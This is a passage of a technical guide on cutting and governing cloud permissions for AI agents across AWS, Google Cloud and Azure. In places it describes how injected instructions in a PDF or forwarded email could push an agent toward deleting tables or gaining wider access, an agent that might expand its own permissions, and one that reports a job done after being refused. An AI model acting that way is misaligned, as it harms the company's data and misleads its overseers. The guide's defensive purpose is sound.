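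Both sign, and set a deadline of the same day for removing the contractor and 9 October for the other changes. They also ask the deployment team to move `review-by` to 2 November. Signing doesn't change anything in AWS, so until somebody edits the two policies, the agent can still delete the table of supplier bank details and the contractor can still assume the agent's role.

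## Reducing, disabling and deleting a role safely

The reviewers of the hypothetical invoice agent could list the permissions it needs because the agent has only four jobs. Most roles are more complex, so someone has to derive the smaller policy from the role's logs, the agent's code, or the tasks people give the agent. Each method misses some permissions the agent needs, and runs fail later as a result.

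### Policies from logs

IAM Access Analyzer can write a policy from a role's past activity. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, it needs a CloudTrail trail, a date range of up to 90 days, and a service role that can read the trail's log files and the last-accessed data. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* lists limits of 25 GB of logs and 100,000 log files per run, so a busy account may need a shorter date range. Access Analyzer can't use trails created by Control Tower, AWS's tool for setting up groups of accounts.

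The result is a template that a person has to finish. Where a policy can limit an action to particular resources, the template has a placeholder for the resource's name. For data events, it lists no actions and asks the user to pick them. The invoice agent's template would look roughly like this:

| What the agent needs | What the template contains |
|---|---|
| `s3:GetObject` on incoming files | S3 as a used service, with no action and no bucket |
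| `s3:PutObject` on archive files | The same entry |
| `dynamodb:PutItem` on one table | DynamoDB as a used service, with no action and no table |
| `bedrock:InvokeModel` on one model | The action, if Access Analyzer supports it, and a placeholder for the model |

A builder who fills the S3 gap by ticking every S3 action is back where the role started. The company's own data-event logs can fill it properly. If the trail also sends its events to CloudWatch Logs, AWS's log store, this query lists each action the role completed and the bucket or table it touched:

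```
filter userIdentity.sessionContext.sessionIssuer.userName = "invoice-agent-role"
| filter not ispresent(errorCode)
| stats count() by eventSource, eventName,
    requestParameters.bucketName, requestParameters.tableName
```

The second line matters because Access Analyzer's own generator, like last-accessed data, also counts denied requests. Its template could include `dynamodb:DeleteTable` because of an attack that a boundary blocked. The generator also never includes `iam:PassRole`, so an agent that legitimately starts programs under another role would lose that ability.

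Access Analyzer can also recommend a replacement for each policy that has an unused-permissions finding. AWS's *Refine unused access using IAM Access Analyzer recommendations* explains that the replacements keep the old policy's resources and conditions, so the invoice agent's new policy would still have `"Resource": "*"`. In AWS's example, the tool replaces `s3:Get*` and `s3:List*` with about 20 narrower entries that still cover every bucket. One of them allows downloading files by torrent, which the tool presumably keeps because AWS doesn't track when a role last used that action.

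The research tool IAM-PolicyRefiner narrows a role's existing policy to fit its access log (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, 2024). In tests on AWS roles, it took less than a minute per role, and the narrower policies still allowed a set of requests that the researchers had held back from the log. That is good evidence against overfitting, but the held-back requests presumably resemble the rest of the log. A job that runs once a year and isn't in the log would still fail. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER* (2026) applies a similar method to each allow rule of a policy and would have the same problem.

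### Policies from code

A program's source code shows which calls it could make, including ones it hasn't made yet. PrivLess, the tool described in *Permissions on the Loose*, finds each call to AWS in a function's source code, looks up the permission that call requires, and traces the bucket or table name where it can. It then compares the result with the policy the developer wrote.

PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 (47.7%) of 789 open-source Lambda applications, which contained 1,293 functions in total. Counting each wildcard as all the actions it covers, developers had granted 538,390 permissions. PrivLess classified 1,896 of them as necessary, a possible cut of 99.65%. That figure mostly reflects the 184 applications with a wildcard in their actions, which held about 98% of all the permissions granted. In the other 605 applications the possible cut was 62%, which is probably a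 better guide for a team that has already replaced its wildcards.

The researchers tested PrivLess's reduced policies on five applications to see whether the applications still worked. One wouldn't deploy at all. For the other four, the researchers called 31 functions with the old policy and with the new one, on real AWS and on an emulator. They count 29 functions as preserved on the emulator and 21 on AWS. Nine of the ten missing from the AWS count never ran there with either policy. The preserved functions include those that failed the same way under both policies, as six of the 21 on AWS did. On AWS, then, 15 functions demonstrably worked under both policies and one stopped working. Across the two environments, the paper attributes one failure to the smaller policy and another to randomness in the application. The researchers also tried actions that PrivLess had removed, and every request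 failed as it should. Five applications are too few to estimate how often a reduced policy breaks something.

The genuine failure involved third-party middleware. PrivLess misses calls that go through another company's library and calls that a program makes directly over HTTP, which makes the policy too narrow.

AWS has a similar tool, open source and launched in late 2025. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot* describes it as a way to produce a baseline policy that builders then review and refine:

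```bash
iam-policy-autopilot generate-policies ./invoice_agent.py \
  --region eu-west-1 --account 111122223333 \
  --service-hints s3 dynamodb bedrock-runtime --pretty
```

The hints matter because the tool matches method names, and several services can share one. For example, AWS says `listAccounts()` could add permissions for both AWS Organizations and Amazon Chime, its meetings service. The tool also can't determine which bucket a program will use if the program picks it while running. The tool can act as a tool server for AI coding assistants, but AWS warns that the assistant may change the policy afterwards, for example by adding resource names it has inferred. A person should therefore review the policy the assistant deploys.

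AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026) says that Terraform definitions help the tool write less permissive policies. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026) announces that it can also generate policies for creating and changing the infrastructure itself. That feature suits the deployment role, which needs very different permissions from the agent's role.

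Reading code works much less well when one of the agent's tools runs whatever the model writes. Compare two tools:

```python
def save_invoice(invoice_id, total):
    table.put_item(Item={"id": invoice_id, "total": total})

def run_python(code):
    exec(code)
```

An analyser can find `dynamodb:PutItem` in the first function. It finds no AWS calls in the second because the model writes them when the agent runs, yet that function can make any call the role allows. The same is true of a shell, or of a tool that takes a service name and an operation as arguments. A policy derived from such code would lack permissions the agent needs. It is better to run these tools under a separate role, as AgentCore's code interpreters allow, and have a person decide what that role may do, than to add a wildcard to the agent's policy. The agent's other tools can keep a policy derived from their code.

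### Permissions worked out for each task

When an agent chooses its own tools, any fixed role is too broad for most of its tasks, as the coding assistant on GitHub showed. One response is to work out the permissions for each task when somebody assigns it.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a small language model that reads a task's description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The data are 600 synthetic prompts from an invented company with six departments, and each prompt is labelled with the minimum permissions it requires. Noyan trained the model on 500 prompts and tested it on the other 100. Each permission has a risk weight from 1 to 3, and an agent that holds all 15 scores 31.

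| What limits the agent | Risk-weighted access removed | Tasks that lose a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed ceiling for each department | 27.9% | 2% |
| The model's prediction for the task | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

No method could reach 100% without stopping all work, since every task needs some access. On average the model left 4.89 of the 31 points, of which only 0.53 were unnecessary, so it removed roughly 98% of the excess. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system must deny needed permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90, but no setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, denied needed permissions on only 11% of tasks when given a few examples, but it granted unnecessary ones on 42%, against 23% for the trained model at the same thresholds. Larger or newer models may do better.

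All the test tasks were legitimate. An attacker who can influence a task's description, for example through a forwarded email that becomes the task, could get the model to predict more access than the real work needs. The department's ceiling would then be the main remaining limit. Noyan also tried rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules added nothing while the model was working. Without the model, they cut 11.5 to 13.6% of the risk-weighted access in three departments but also blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

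Parkinson and colleagues propose letting the agent see what its access costs while it plans. The agent starts each task with a small baseline and can borrow more, within limits its owner sets, for a limited time and from a budget that refills. The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where w is the power of each borrowed permission (1 to read, 3 to write, 9 to administer), h rises with repeated requests, and s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. Their example is a coding agent that has to repair a failing build. If it reads the code first and borrows write access only when it has a fix, it holds write access for 6 minutes and spends 93 units. Asking for both at the start, for 20 minutes, would cost 240 units.

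The paper gives only a worked example with illustrative parameters, not an experiment, so nobody knows how much excess access the scheme would remove or how many tasks it would break. It is also unknown whether a model would economise because a tool showed it a price, but the scheme's limits don't depend on that, because a separate program issues the credentials.

On AWS, a session policy can already limit a session to one task's permissions:

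```bash
aws sts assume-role --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/coding-agent-role \
  --role-session-name summarise-issues-0412 --duration-seconds 900 \
  --policy file://task-policy.json
```

The program that chooses the policy must run outside the agent, or an injected instruction could simply ask for a wider one.

### Matching the method to the agent

| | Logs | Code | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
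| Evidence | What the role has done | Calls written in the source | What somebody asked for |
| Main gap | Jobs that didn't run in the period | Calls that a model writes while running | Needs that the description doesn't reveal |
| Test of broken work | Held-back requests still allowed | One genuine failure in four applications that ran | 23% of 100 tasks denied something they needed |
| Best use | A fixed workflow that has run through its full cycle | A fixed workflow, before launch | An agent that chooses its own tools |

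For a fixed workflow, code and logs work well together. The code shows which actions the role needs, data-event logs show which buckets and tables it uses, and the owner adds anything that runs too rarely to appear in either.

For an agent that chooses its own tools, the owner should set the most the role may ever do, excluding anything destructive, and each task should get fewer permissions than that. Denying a quarter of tasks something they need would be unacceptable in most companies, so it is sensible to begin with the observe-only mode in Noyan's proposal, which logs what it would have blocked. After a few weeks, a company could enforce the predictions only for its riskiest permissions and allow the harmless ones.

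### The invoice agent's new policies

The invoice agent and the model's identifier are invented. The agent is a fixed workflow, and its reviewers have already agreed which permissions to keep. Its new permissions policy has four actions, each on named resources.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadIncomingInvoices",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
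      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/incoming/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "WriteArchiveFiles",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/archive/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "WriteInvoiceRows",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "dynamodb:PutItem",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/invoices"
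    },
    {
      "Sid": "ExtractAmounts",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-1::foundation-model/example.extractor-v1"
    }
  ]
}
```

The trust policy drops the contractor and ties AgentCore to this one agent:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "InvoiceRuntimeOnly",
      "Effect": "Allow",
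      "Principal": { "Service": "bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com" },
      "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceAccount": "111122223333" },
        "ArnLike": {
          "aws:SourceArn": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:runtime/invoice_agent-K7mQ2xWv9T"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The example leaves out the separate statement that a real role often needs for AgentCore's image, log and trace permissions.

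The new policy allows two S3 actions. The old one allowed all of them, but published counts of "all" vary. *Permissions on the Loose* puts `s3:*` at 229 actions in one place and 106 in another. AWS publishes a machine-readable service file for S3, and this command counts the actions in a downloaded copy:

```bash
jq '.Actions | length' s3.json
```

Even with the lower of the paper's two figures, the number of S3 actions falls by 98%. The change in resources, which is not included in this count, is at least as important. The old policy covered every file in every bucket, and the new one covers two folders of one bucket.

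### Changing a live role in stages

The company should remove the contractor's account from the trust policy at once. He has no work left to do, so this can't break a legitimate job. Narrowing the agent's own permissions can stop the payment figures from arriving, so the company should do that in stages.

**Save the old policies.** IAM keeps up to five versions of a managed policy but no history of an inline one, and saving an inline policy under the same name overwrites it. Suppose the contractor wrote the policy inline and called it `pilot`:

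```bash
aws iam get-role-policy --role-name invoice-agent-role --policy-name pilot \
  --query PolicyDocument > old-permissions.json
aws iam get-role --role-name invoice-agent-role \
  --query Role.AssumeRolePolicyDocument > old-trust.json
```

**Test the new policy without deploying it.** IAM's policy simulator evaluates requests against a policy's text:

```bash
aws iam simulate-custom-policy \
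  --policy-input-list "$(cat new-permissions.json)" \
  --action-names dynamodb:PutItem dynamodb:DeleteItem dynamodb:DeleteTable \
  --resource-arns arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/invoices \
  --query 'EvaluationResults[].[EvalActionName,EvalDecision]' --output text
```

The result should be `allowed` for the first action and `implicitDeny` for the other two. Testing the refusals matters because a policy that still allows everything would pass a test that covered only the actions the agent should take.

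The team tests the new policy on a second copy of the agent, which has its own role and receives one supplier's invoices for a few days. Somebody also triggers an archive run by hand, since the next scheduled one is in November.

**Watch for refusals.** This query finds them:

```
filter userIdentity.sessionContext.sessionIssuer.userName = "invoice-agent-copy-role"
| filter errorCode like /AccessDenied|UnauthorizedOperation/
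| stats count() by eventSource, eventName, errorMessage
```

Refusals of file and row requests appear in the logs only if data-event logging is on. With agents, finding no refusals isn't enough. A conventional program usually stops when AWS refuses a request, but an agent may try another tool, or carry on and report that the job is done. The team should therefore also check that the number of new rows matches the number of PDFs.

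The team moves the live role to the new policy by attaching that policy and then removing the old one. While both are attached, the role has everything that either allows, so its access shrinks only when the team removes the old policy. If the company requires a permissions boundary, someone has to attach it first. If something fails, restoring `old-permissions.json` takes one command, but it also brings back every wildcard in the old policy, so the restored policy should stay in place for only a few hours.

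As the last step, the team can delete the copy and its role once the live agent has run normally for about a week. It should keep the saved policies until the November archive run has succeeded.

### Sessions that are already open

Changing a role's permissions policies also affects open sessions, because AWS evaluates those policies at each request, but changing its trust policy affects only new sessions. If the contractor assumed the invoice agent's role five minutes before the company removed his account, his temporary credentials remain valid until they expire, which could take up to 12 hours.

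The IAM console has a button to revoke a role's active sessions. It adds an inline policy that denies everything to credentials issued before a given moment:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "DateLessThan": { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-10-05T15:00:00Z" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
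```

The company has to change the trust policy first. Otherwise the contractor can request a new session after the cut-off, and the denial won't apply to it. The denial also covers the agent's own open sessions and may interrupt a run, so it's best applied between batches of invoices. Parkinson and colleagues point out that revocation takes time to spread, that systems may cache tokens, and that requests already in progress complete. If an outsider could have copied data in the few minutes before revocation takes full effect, the company has to check the CloudTrail logs.

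### Retiring a stale role

Deleting an idle role is the one step that nobody can undo. The safer start is to deny all its actions and leave the rest of the role alone. Take another invented role, left over from a translation pilot:

```bash
aws iam put-role-policy --role-name translation-pilot-role \
  --policy-name quarantine --policy-document \
  '{"Version":"2012-10-17","Statement":[{"Effect":"Deny","Action":"*","Resource":"*"}]}'
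```

The denial also blocks access that bucket policies grant. If a forgotten job fails, deleting the `quarantine` policy restores the role's previous access. The failure also leaves an access-denied event with the role's name, which often helps identify who still depends on the role.

The wait should be longer than the gap between runs of the least frequent job that anyone knows the role might do. That means at least 100 days for a quarterly job and about 13 months for a yearly one. If nobody knows what the role was for, 13 months is the cautious choice. Waiting that long adds little risk, because the role can do nothing while the denial is in place. Someone could still copy the role or remove the denial, so the `owner` and `review-by` tags should stay on it.

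Before the deletion, somebody should save the role's policies, tags and trust policy, and look for bucket policies and other roles' trust policies that name it. IAM then requires the role to be empty:

```bash
aws iam list-attached-role-policies --role-name translation-pilot-role
aws iam list-role-policies --role-name translation-pilot-role
# detach the first kind, delete the second, then:
aws iam delete-role --role-name translation-pilot-role
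```

Recreating a deleted role under the same name doesn't restore the access that bucket policies and trust policies gave it. Each role has a hidden unique identifier that begins with `AROA`, and when one of these policies names a role as its principal, AWS stores that identifier instead of the name. After the deletion, the policy shows the deleted role's identifier. The new role has a different one, so the policy doesn't give it access until somebody saves the policy again with the new role as the principal.

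This protects the company if someone unconnected to the old agent creates a role with the same name, but not where a policy compares the name as text. A condition on `aws:PrincipalArn`, like the one that lets `agent-deployment` change tags, matches any role with the specified name and account. So a search for leftover references to a deleted role should cover conditions as well as principals.

### Granting whatever the error names

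A trimmed role usually regains excess access the same way it first got it, when somebody grants whatever permission an access error lists. AWS's errors make this easy because they include the role, the action and often the resource. AWS's IAM Policy Autopilot automates the fix with its `fix-access-denied` command, which takes the text of an error and can change the policy to allow the refused action. With the `--yes` option, it does so without asking for confirmation. That may be reasonable for a developer's own experiment, but not for an agent's role, because an injected instruction may have caused the refused request. An agent whose role can edit policies could even run the command to expand its own access.

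The test to apply before any grant is whether the role's owner would have approved this action on this resource, for the purpose on the role's tag, if the error had never happened. These steps usually settle it:

1. Find what the agent was reading when it made the request, and check it for planted instructions.
2. Check whether anybody changed the prompt, the model or the tools since the last run that worked.
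3. Run the task again with the permissions the role has. The model may manage with a weaker tool.
4. If the owner agrees that the access is necessary, add the one action on the one resource through the release pipeline, and record who agreed.

Four errors that the invoice agent might produce show how differently the answers can come out:

| Refused request | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
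| `dynamodb:DeleteTable` on the bank details table | An injected instruction | Grant nothing, and investigate the PDF |
| `s3:GetObject` on a PDF that isn't there | S3 reports a missing file as access denied when the caller can't list the bucket | Grant nothing, and find out where the file went |
| `s3:PutObject` in a new folder, `archive-2027/` | Finance renamed the folder | Confirm with the owner, then change the resource |
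| `dynamodb:Query` on the invoice table | Someone added a duplicate check to the prompt | Send it to a review, as a new job |

The second row is likely to mislead people. Under the old policy, `s3:*` let the agent list the bucket, so a missing file produced a "not found" error. Under the new policy, a missing file looks like a missing permission, and this will probably happen in the first week.

### Measuring progress

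The number of active findings is the easiest figure to report and to improve, because archiving findings lowers it without removing any access. Counting the findings that AWS marks as Resolved is better, but AWS also resolves a finding when the permission is used, so a script that called every unneeded action once a month would clear the list.

Measures taken from the policies themselves are harder to cheat:

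| Measure | Where it comes from | How it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent roles that allow any action on the forbidden list | The forbidden-access check, run on every policy | Somebody removes the action |
| Agent roles that can reach an invented bucket or table | The same check with made-up resources | Somebody names the real resources |
| Outside accounts that agent roles trust | The trust policies | Somebody removes the account |
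| Median number of actions per role, with wildcards expanded | The policies and AWS's service files | Somebody shortens the policies |
| Signed reductions in force by their deadline | Signed policies compared with current ones | Somebody makes the change |
| Removed permissions that came back within 90 days | Successive versions of each policy | Reviewers cut more accurately, and fewer people grant on error |

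The fourth should be a median because a few roles with wildcards can dominate an average, as they did in the Lambda study. The last should be above zero, and a few per cent seems healthier, because if no permission is ever restored, the reviewers are probably removing only what was certain to be safe. The list of roles has to come from the searches of agents and trust policies, because a list built from tags omits any role that has lost its tag.

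Once the team has changed both policies, the invented invoice agent's own figures would be these:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| S3 actions allowed | All | 2 |
| Buckets it can reach | Every one in the account | Two folders of one |
| Tables it can change | Every one in the account | 1 |
| Models it can call | Every one | 1 |
| Outside accounts that can assume the role | 1 | 0 |
| Forbidden actions it allows, of the three checked | 2 | 0 |

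## The same checks on Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud

An AWS role is both an identity and a set of permissions. On Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud, a role is only a named list of permissions that many accounts can hold. The equivalent of an AWS agent role is therefore the account the agent runs under plus everything granted to that account, and those grants may be in several places.

### How Google Cloud grants access

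Google Cloud arranges resources in a tree, with the organisation at the top, then folders, then projects, then single resources such as a storage bucket. An administrator can attach an allow policy at each level. The policy's role bindings each give one role to one or more principals, and every level below inherits them. If R(x) is what a principal's bindings at level x allow, its granted access to a bucket is

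R(bucket) ∪ R(project) ∪ R(folders) ∪ R(organisation)

A bucket's own allow policy can't cancel a binding on the project that contains it. An agent with a modest role on a whole project can reach every bucket in it, and a reviewer who looks only at a bucket's policy won't see why.

Custom roles on Google Cloud list their permissions one by one, so they contain no asterisks to search for. The broad grants are the basic roles Owner, Editor and Viewer. Editor includes more than 3,000 permissions, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*.

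An agent on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems, can act under three kinds of account:

- **A service agent.** Google creates and manages this account so that its own service can reach the customer's resources.
- **A service account.** The company creates this one and decides what it may do. Several agents can share it.
- **An agent identity.** This names a single agent. The sample in Google Cloud's *Persistence*, a page about a security finding, is a long path that starts with `principal://agents.global`, gives the organisation, project and location, and ends with the agent's own identifier.

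That last part serves the same purpose as the `agent-id` tag on AWS. The path doesn't name an owner, so a company has to record the owner somewhere else.

### The default account of Vertex AI agents

In March 2026, a month before its study of AWS's starter toolkit appeared, Unit 42 published research on what a Vertex AI agent could do if its builder chose no account for it. The researchers deployed an agent built with Google's Agent Development Kit. The Hacker News (2026) reported their findings that the account behind it, called a service agent, had excessive permissions by default and that a compromised agent could obtain the account's credentials. With those credentials, Unit 42 could read all the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project. According to the trade site Security MEA, the same access extended to Google's own restricted repositories of container images.

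Google responded by updating its documentation and urging customers to use their own service account instead of the default, according to TechRadar's *What if the AI agent you just deployed was secretly working against*. AWS's response to Unit 42's report on the AWS toolkit was similar.

XM Cyber, another security company, reported two related weaknesses, one in Vertex AI's hosting service for agents and one in its service for Ray, a system for distributed computing. In both, someone with minimal permissions in a project could take control of a service agent that had far broader permissions. Google told the company that the services were "working as intended". This may be reasonable, since a service agent needs broad access to serve customers who have configured nothing. But a customer can't rely on project permissions to keep a junior builder away from data if the builder can take control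 of an account with more access.

Both companies sell products for this kind of problem, and both reports describe demonstrations, not attacks on real customers. Still, anyone can check the main claim by looking up which roles the service agent holds.

### Role recommendations

Google Cloud's IAM recommender finds excess access by comparing the permissions a principal holds through a role with those the principal has used in the last 90 days, or since the grant if that is more recent. If it finds excess, it suggests removing the role or replacing it with a smaller one, but it never applies the change itself.

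```bash
gcloud recommender recommendations list --project=example-project \
  --location=global --recommender=google.iam.policy.Recommender
```

The recommender uses a period of at most 90 days, whereas AWS's unused-access analyser allows 365. By default, the recommender waits 90 days before making a recommendation, though an administrator can shorten the wait to 60 or 30 days for roles granted on a project. By the estimate used earlier for AWS, a permission that an agent needs about once every 90 days has a 37% chance of looking unused over 90 days and a 72% chance over 30 days.

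To reduce these errors, the recommender adds predicted need to observed use. A machine-learning model looks for permissions in the principal's current role that it is likely to need later. The model has three sources of evidence:

1. If many customers' principals that use permissions A and B also use C, a principal that has used A and B may need C.
2. If one of Google's own predefined roles groups certain permissions, they probably belong together.
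3. If two permissions have similar names and meanings, they are likely to go together.

Google trains the model on usage patterns from across its cloud, after removing identities and any pattern that is too rare. In Google Cloud's example, a service account has the Editor role, which includes 5,069 permissions in the sample output. The account used four of them in 90 days, to create, delete, read and list stored files. The model added permission to look up the project, and the recommender proposed replacing Editor with the Storage Object Admin role.

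The prediction probably works best for ordinary programs. An agent's yearly export to an unusual service is the kind of rare pattern that Google drops from the training data. Google's overview includes no figures for how often the predictions are right.

Removing thousands of permissions can still leave a dangerous role. An agent with Storage Object Admin on a project can delete every file in every bucket there, even if it only ever touched one. In another of Google's worked examples, the recommendation removes 2,998 permissions but grants the Service Account User role on the whole project. That role lets its holder run programs as the project's service accounts, much as `iam:PassRole` does on AWS.

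Google Cloud's usage data can also make unneeded permissions look necessary. A call to `testIamPermissions`, which checks whether the caller has certain permissions, counts as using every permission checked. An agent may make such calls to test its own access, or a monitoring script may make them for it.

The bigger problem is that the recommender does not cover every account or role. It gives advice on service agents only if they hold a basic role, so an excessive service-agent role of the kind Unit 42 found produces no recommendation. Agent identities are not on Google's list of principal types that the recommender analyses. The recommender also does not cover roles with conditions, or roles granted on anything except buckets, BigQuery datasets, projects, folders and organisations. Of the three kinds of account, only an ordinary service account gets full coverage, so a company has to choose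 between an agent identity, which belongs to one agent, and a service account, which the recommender can assess. One service account per agent seems the better choice until Google extends the list.

Recommendations about basic roles on projects, folders and organisations are free. The rest require a paid tier of Security Command Center, Google's console for security findings.

### Idle accounts and the limits above them

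The recommender also reports service accounts that nobody has used for 90 days:

```bash
gcloud recommender insights list --project=example-project \
  --location=global --insight-type=google.iam.serviceAccount.Insight
```

This report covers service accounts, so it probably won't list an idle agent identity. The safe response is to disable an idle account and wait before deleting it, as with the quarantine policy on AWS.

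Google's related lateral movement insights list service accounts from one project that can impersonate service accounts in another. They show which accounts each one can impersonate and whether it has done so in the last 90 days. Google rates all of these insights as low severity.

Two kinds of policy on Google Cloud limit an agent whatever its roles allow. A deny policy names principals and the permissions they may not use, and Google Cloud checks it before any allow policy. A team can attach it to an organisation, folder or project, and it is the nearest equivalent to a service control policy. Deny policies don't support every permission, so a team should check Google's list before relying on a rule. A principal access boundary policy limits which resources a set of principals is eligible to reach. It could confine all agents to one project, so that a mistaken grant elsewhere has no effect.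 Unlike AWS's permissions boundary, it restricts resources and not actions, so it can't stop an agent deleting files inside that project.

### When an agent grants a role to someone else

Security Command Center has a detector for AI agents that grant someone a sensitive role. It reads the audit log and reports the agent's identity, the roles it granted and who received them. Severity is High for the most sensitive roles and Medium for the next tier. In Google Cloud's sample finding, an agent gives a person the administrator role for Secret Manager, which stores passwords and keys, and the severity is only Medium. Few agents have any reason to grant roles, so every such finding deserves a look the same day.

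Google suggests contacting the project's owner and considering whether to delete the agent, and possibly its service account. It warns that deleting the account will cut off other resources that use it. Deleting the agent doesn't undo the grant, so somebody also has to remove the new binding. The finding arrives after the role has taken effect, but where Google supports it, a deny policy against changing allow policies would prevent the grant.

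### Microsoft's two permission systems

An agent on Microsoft's cloud can get access through either Azure or Microsoft Entra ID. Azure, which holds virtual machines, databases and storage, uses role assignments. Each assignment gives a principal a role over a scope, which can be a management group, a subscription, a resource group or one resource. Lower levels inherit from higher ones, as on Google Cloud. Entra ID, the company's directory of users and applications, has its own directory roles and also records permissions to call interfaces such as Microsoft Graph, which covers mail, files and calendars. An agent with no Azure role might still be able to read every mailbox in the company through Graph.

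Until recently, agents usually signed in as service principals, the directory's accounts for applications. Microsoft now warns that service principals give agents "no enforced sponsorship", as quoted by Daily.Entra.News (2026), a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Its answer is Entra Agent ID, which Compass Security (2026) describes as an addition to the existing service-principal system, not a replacement. It has four kinds of object:

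| Object | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Agent identity blueprint | A template from which agent identities are created |
| Blueprint principal | The blueprint's presence in one tenant, a company's own directory |
| Agent identity | The account one agent signs in with |
| Agent user | An optional user account, for services that expect a person |

Agent identities inherit some permissions from their blueprint, so one broad grant to the blueprint reaches every agent made from it. In Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and an agent gets its own only when it is published, according to Microsoft. This repeats the shared-role problem during development, when agents change most.

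A company's list of agents has to include both the new identities and any old service principals. The number of old service principals is shrinking. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving agents built in Copilot Studio, its low-code tool, to Entra identities, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*.

### A human sponsor for every agent

On AWS, a company has to build its own rule requiring people to name an owner. Microsoft Entra requires anyone who creates an agent identity or blueprint to name a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose. Owners, who manage settings and credentials, are optional.

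Microsoft's sponsor requirement for agents can be met without much thought. If a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Microsoft makes that user the sponsor, so the person who chose the agent's permissions also answers for whether they are needed. A guest account can be a sponsor, so an agent's only sponsor may be an outside contractor. A group can also be a sponsor, but if it has a hundred members, possibly none of them will take responsibility for the agent.

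If a sponsor leaves the organisation, sponsorship passes automatically to their manager. This avoids the stale `owner` tags of the AWS scheme, but it can make a manager responsible for many agents they don't know about. Sponsors can disable an agent and request access for it, but they can't change its settings, and only an owner or administrator can re-enable it.

### Access that expires

Entra can give an agent time-limited access through an access package, a bundle of permissions with rules on who may request it, who approves it and when access ends. For agents, a package can contain security group memberships, directory roles and API permissions. Microsoft excludes application roles, SAP roles and SharePoint site roles. It does not list Azure roles among the permissions an agent can receive directly, but a security group can hold them.

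The sponsor gets a notice as the end date approaches and can ask for an extension, which may go back to the approvers. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends. On AWS, the same effect requires a condition with an end date. Permissions granted outside a package have no such end date, and an agent may have both kinds.

The agent can also request a package itself. An approver should treat such a request like an access-denied error and find out what the agent was reading.

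Reviews have existed for longer. *Introducing Azure AD access reviews for service principals* (Simons, 2021) announced them for service principals in privileged roles. Microsoft (2026) told customers in May that sponsors or owners could be required to confirm periodically that an agent was still needed, but that companies ran these reviews by hand. By autumn 2026, lifecycle policies in preview set the schedule, the minimum number of sponsors and what happens if nobody replies. Another preview, described in Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, lets a reviewer approve or deny a whole access package. When the review ends, a denial removes everything the package granted.

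A separate preview feature handles idle agents. It notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. The year between disabling and deletion leaves time to notice that an agent was needed for a yearly job. For a quarterly job, the policy may disable the agent just before the job is due. The warning goes to an agent's owners and not its sponsors, although Entra requires only a sponsor. Administrators can name fallback recipients, ideally before turning the policy on.

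### How far an Azure wildcard reaches

Azure roles can contain wildcards. A custom role lists allowed operations in `Actions`, such as `Microsoft.Storage/*`, and excludes some of them with `NotActions`. The part before the first slash is the resource provider, Azure's term for a service. An asterisk can also appear in the middle of a name, though Microsoft's built-in roles avoid this.

To measure the reach of such patterns, Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, arranges all Azure operations in a tree, splitting their names at dots and slashes. Two operations u and v share part of their path from the root, and the depth of their last common point shows how closely related they are. The diameter of a set of permissions P is the smallest such depth among all its pairs:

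Diam(P) = min depth(LCA(u, v)), over all u ≠ v in P

where LCA is the last common point. The name is misleading, because a smaller diameter means a wider reach. Take `Microsoft.Api*/write`. It matches operations in `Microsoft.ApiCenter`, a catalogue of interfaces, and in `Microsoft.ApiManagement`, which runs them. The two paths share only `Microsoft`, at depth 1, so the diameter is 1. A builder who meant only the catalogue has also granted write access to a different service.

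Parisel searched for the wildcard with the widest reach for each of the 15,481 operations that Azure listed in June 2025, leaving out obvious wildcards like `Microsoft.*`. For about half of the operations, the search found a pattern that crosses into another service. Nearly all the rest had a diameter of 2, meaning the pattern stays within one service, and fewer than 3% had a diameter of 3 or more.

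The search looked for the worst case, so the result shows what wildcards can do, not what companies write. The measure also does not account for harm. `Microsoft.Operat*s/read` scores 1 but allows only reading, while `Microsoft.AVS/*/action` scores 2 and includes listing administrator credentials. The paper also seems to misfile `Microsoft.Comp*s/action`, which it lists among the patterns that score 2. That pattern matches two different services, so it should score 1.

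Parisel's tool, Belshazaar, is the more useful part for a reviewer because it expands a wildcard into the operations it covers. For example, `Microsoft.AAD/*` without its read and delete operations allows five operations. `NotActions` removes operations only from the role that contains it, so a second role may still grant them to the agent.

### Refusing wildcards with Azure Policy

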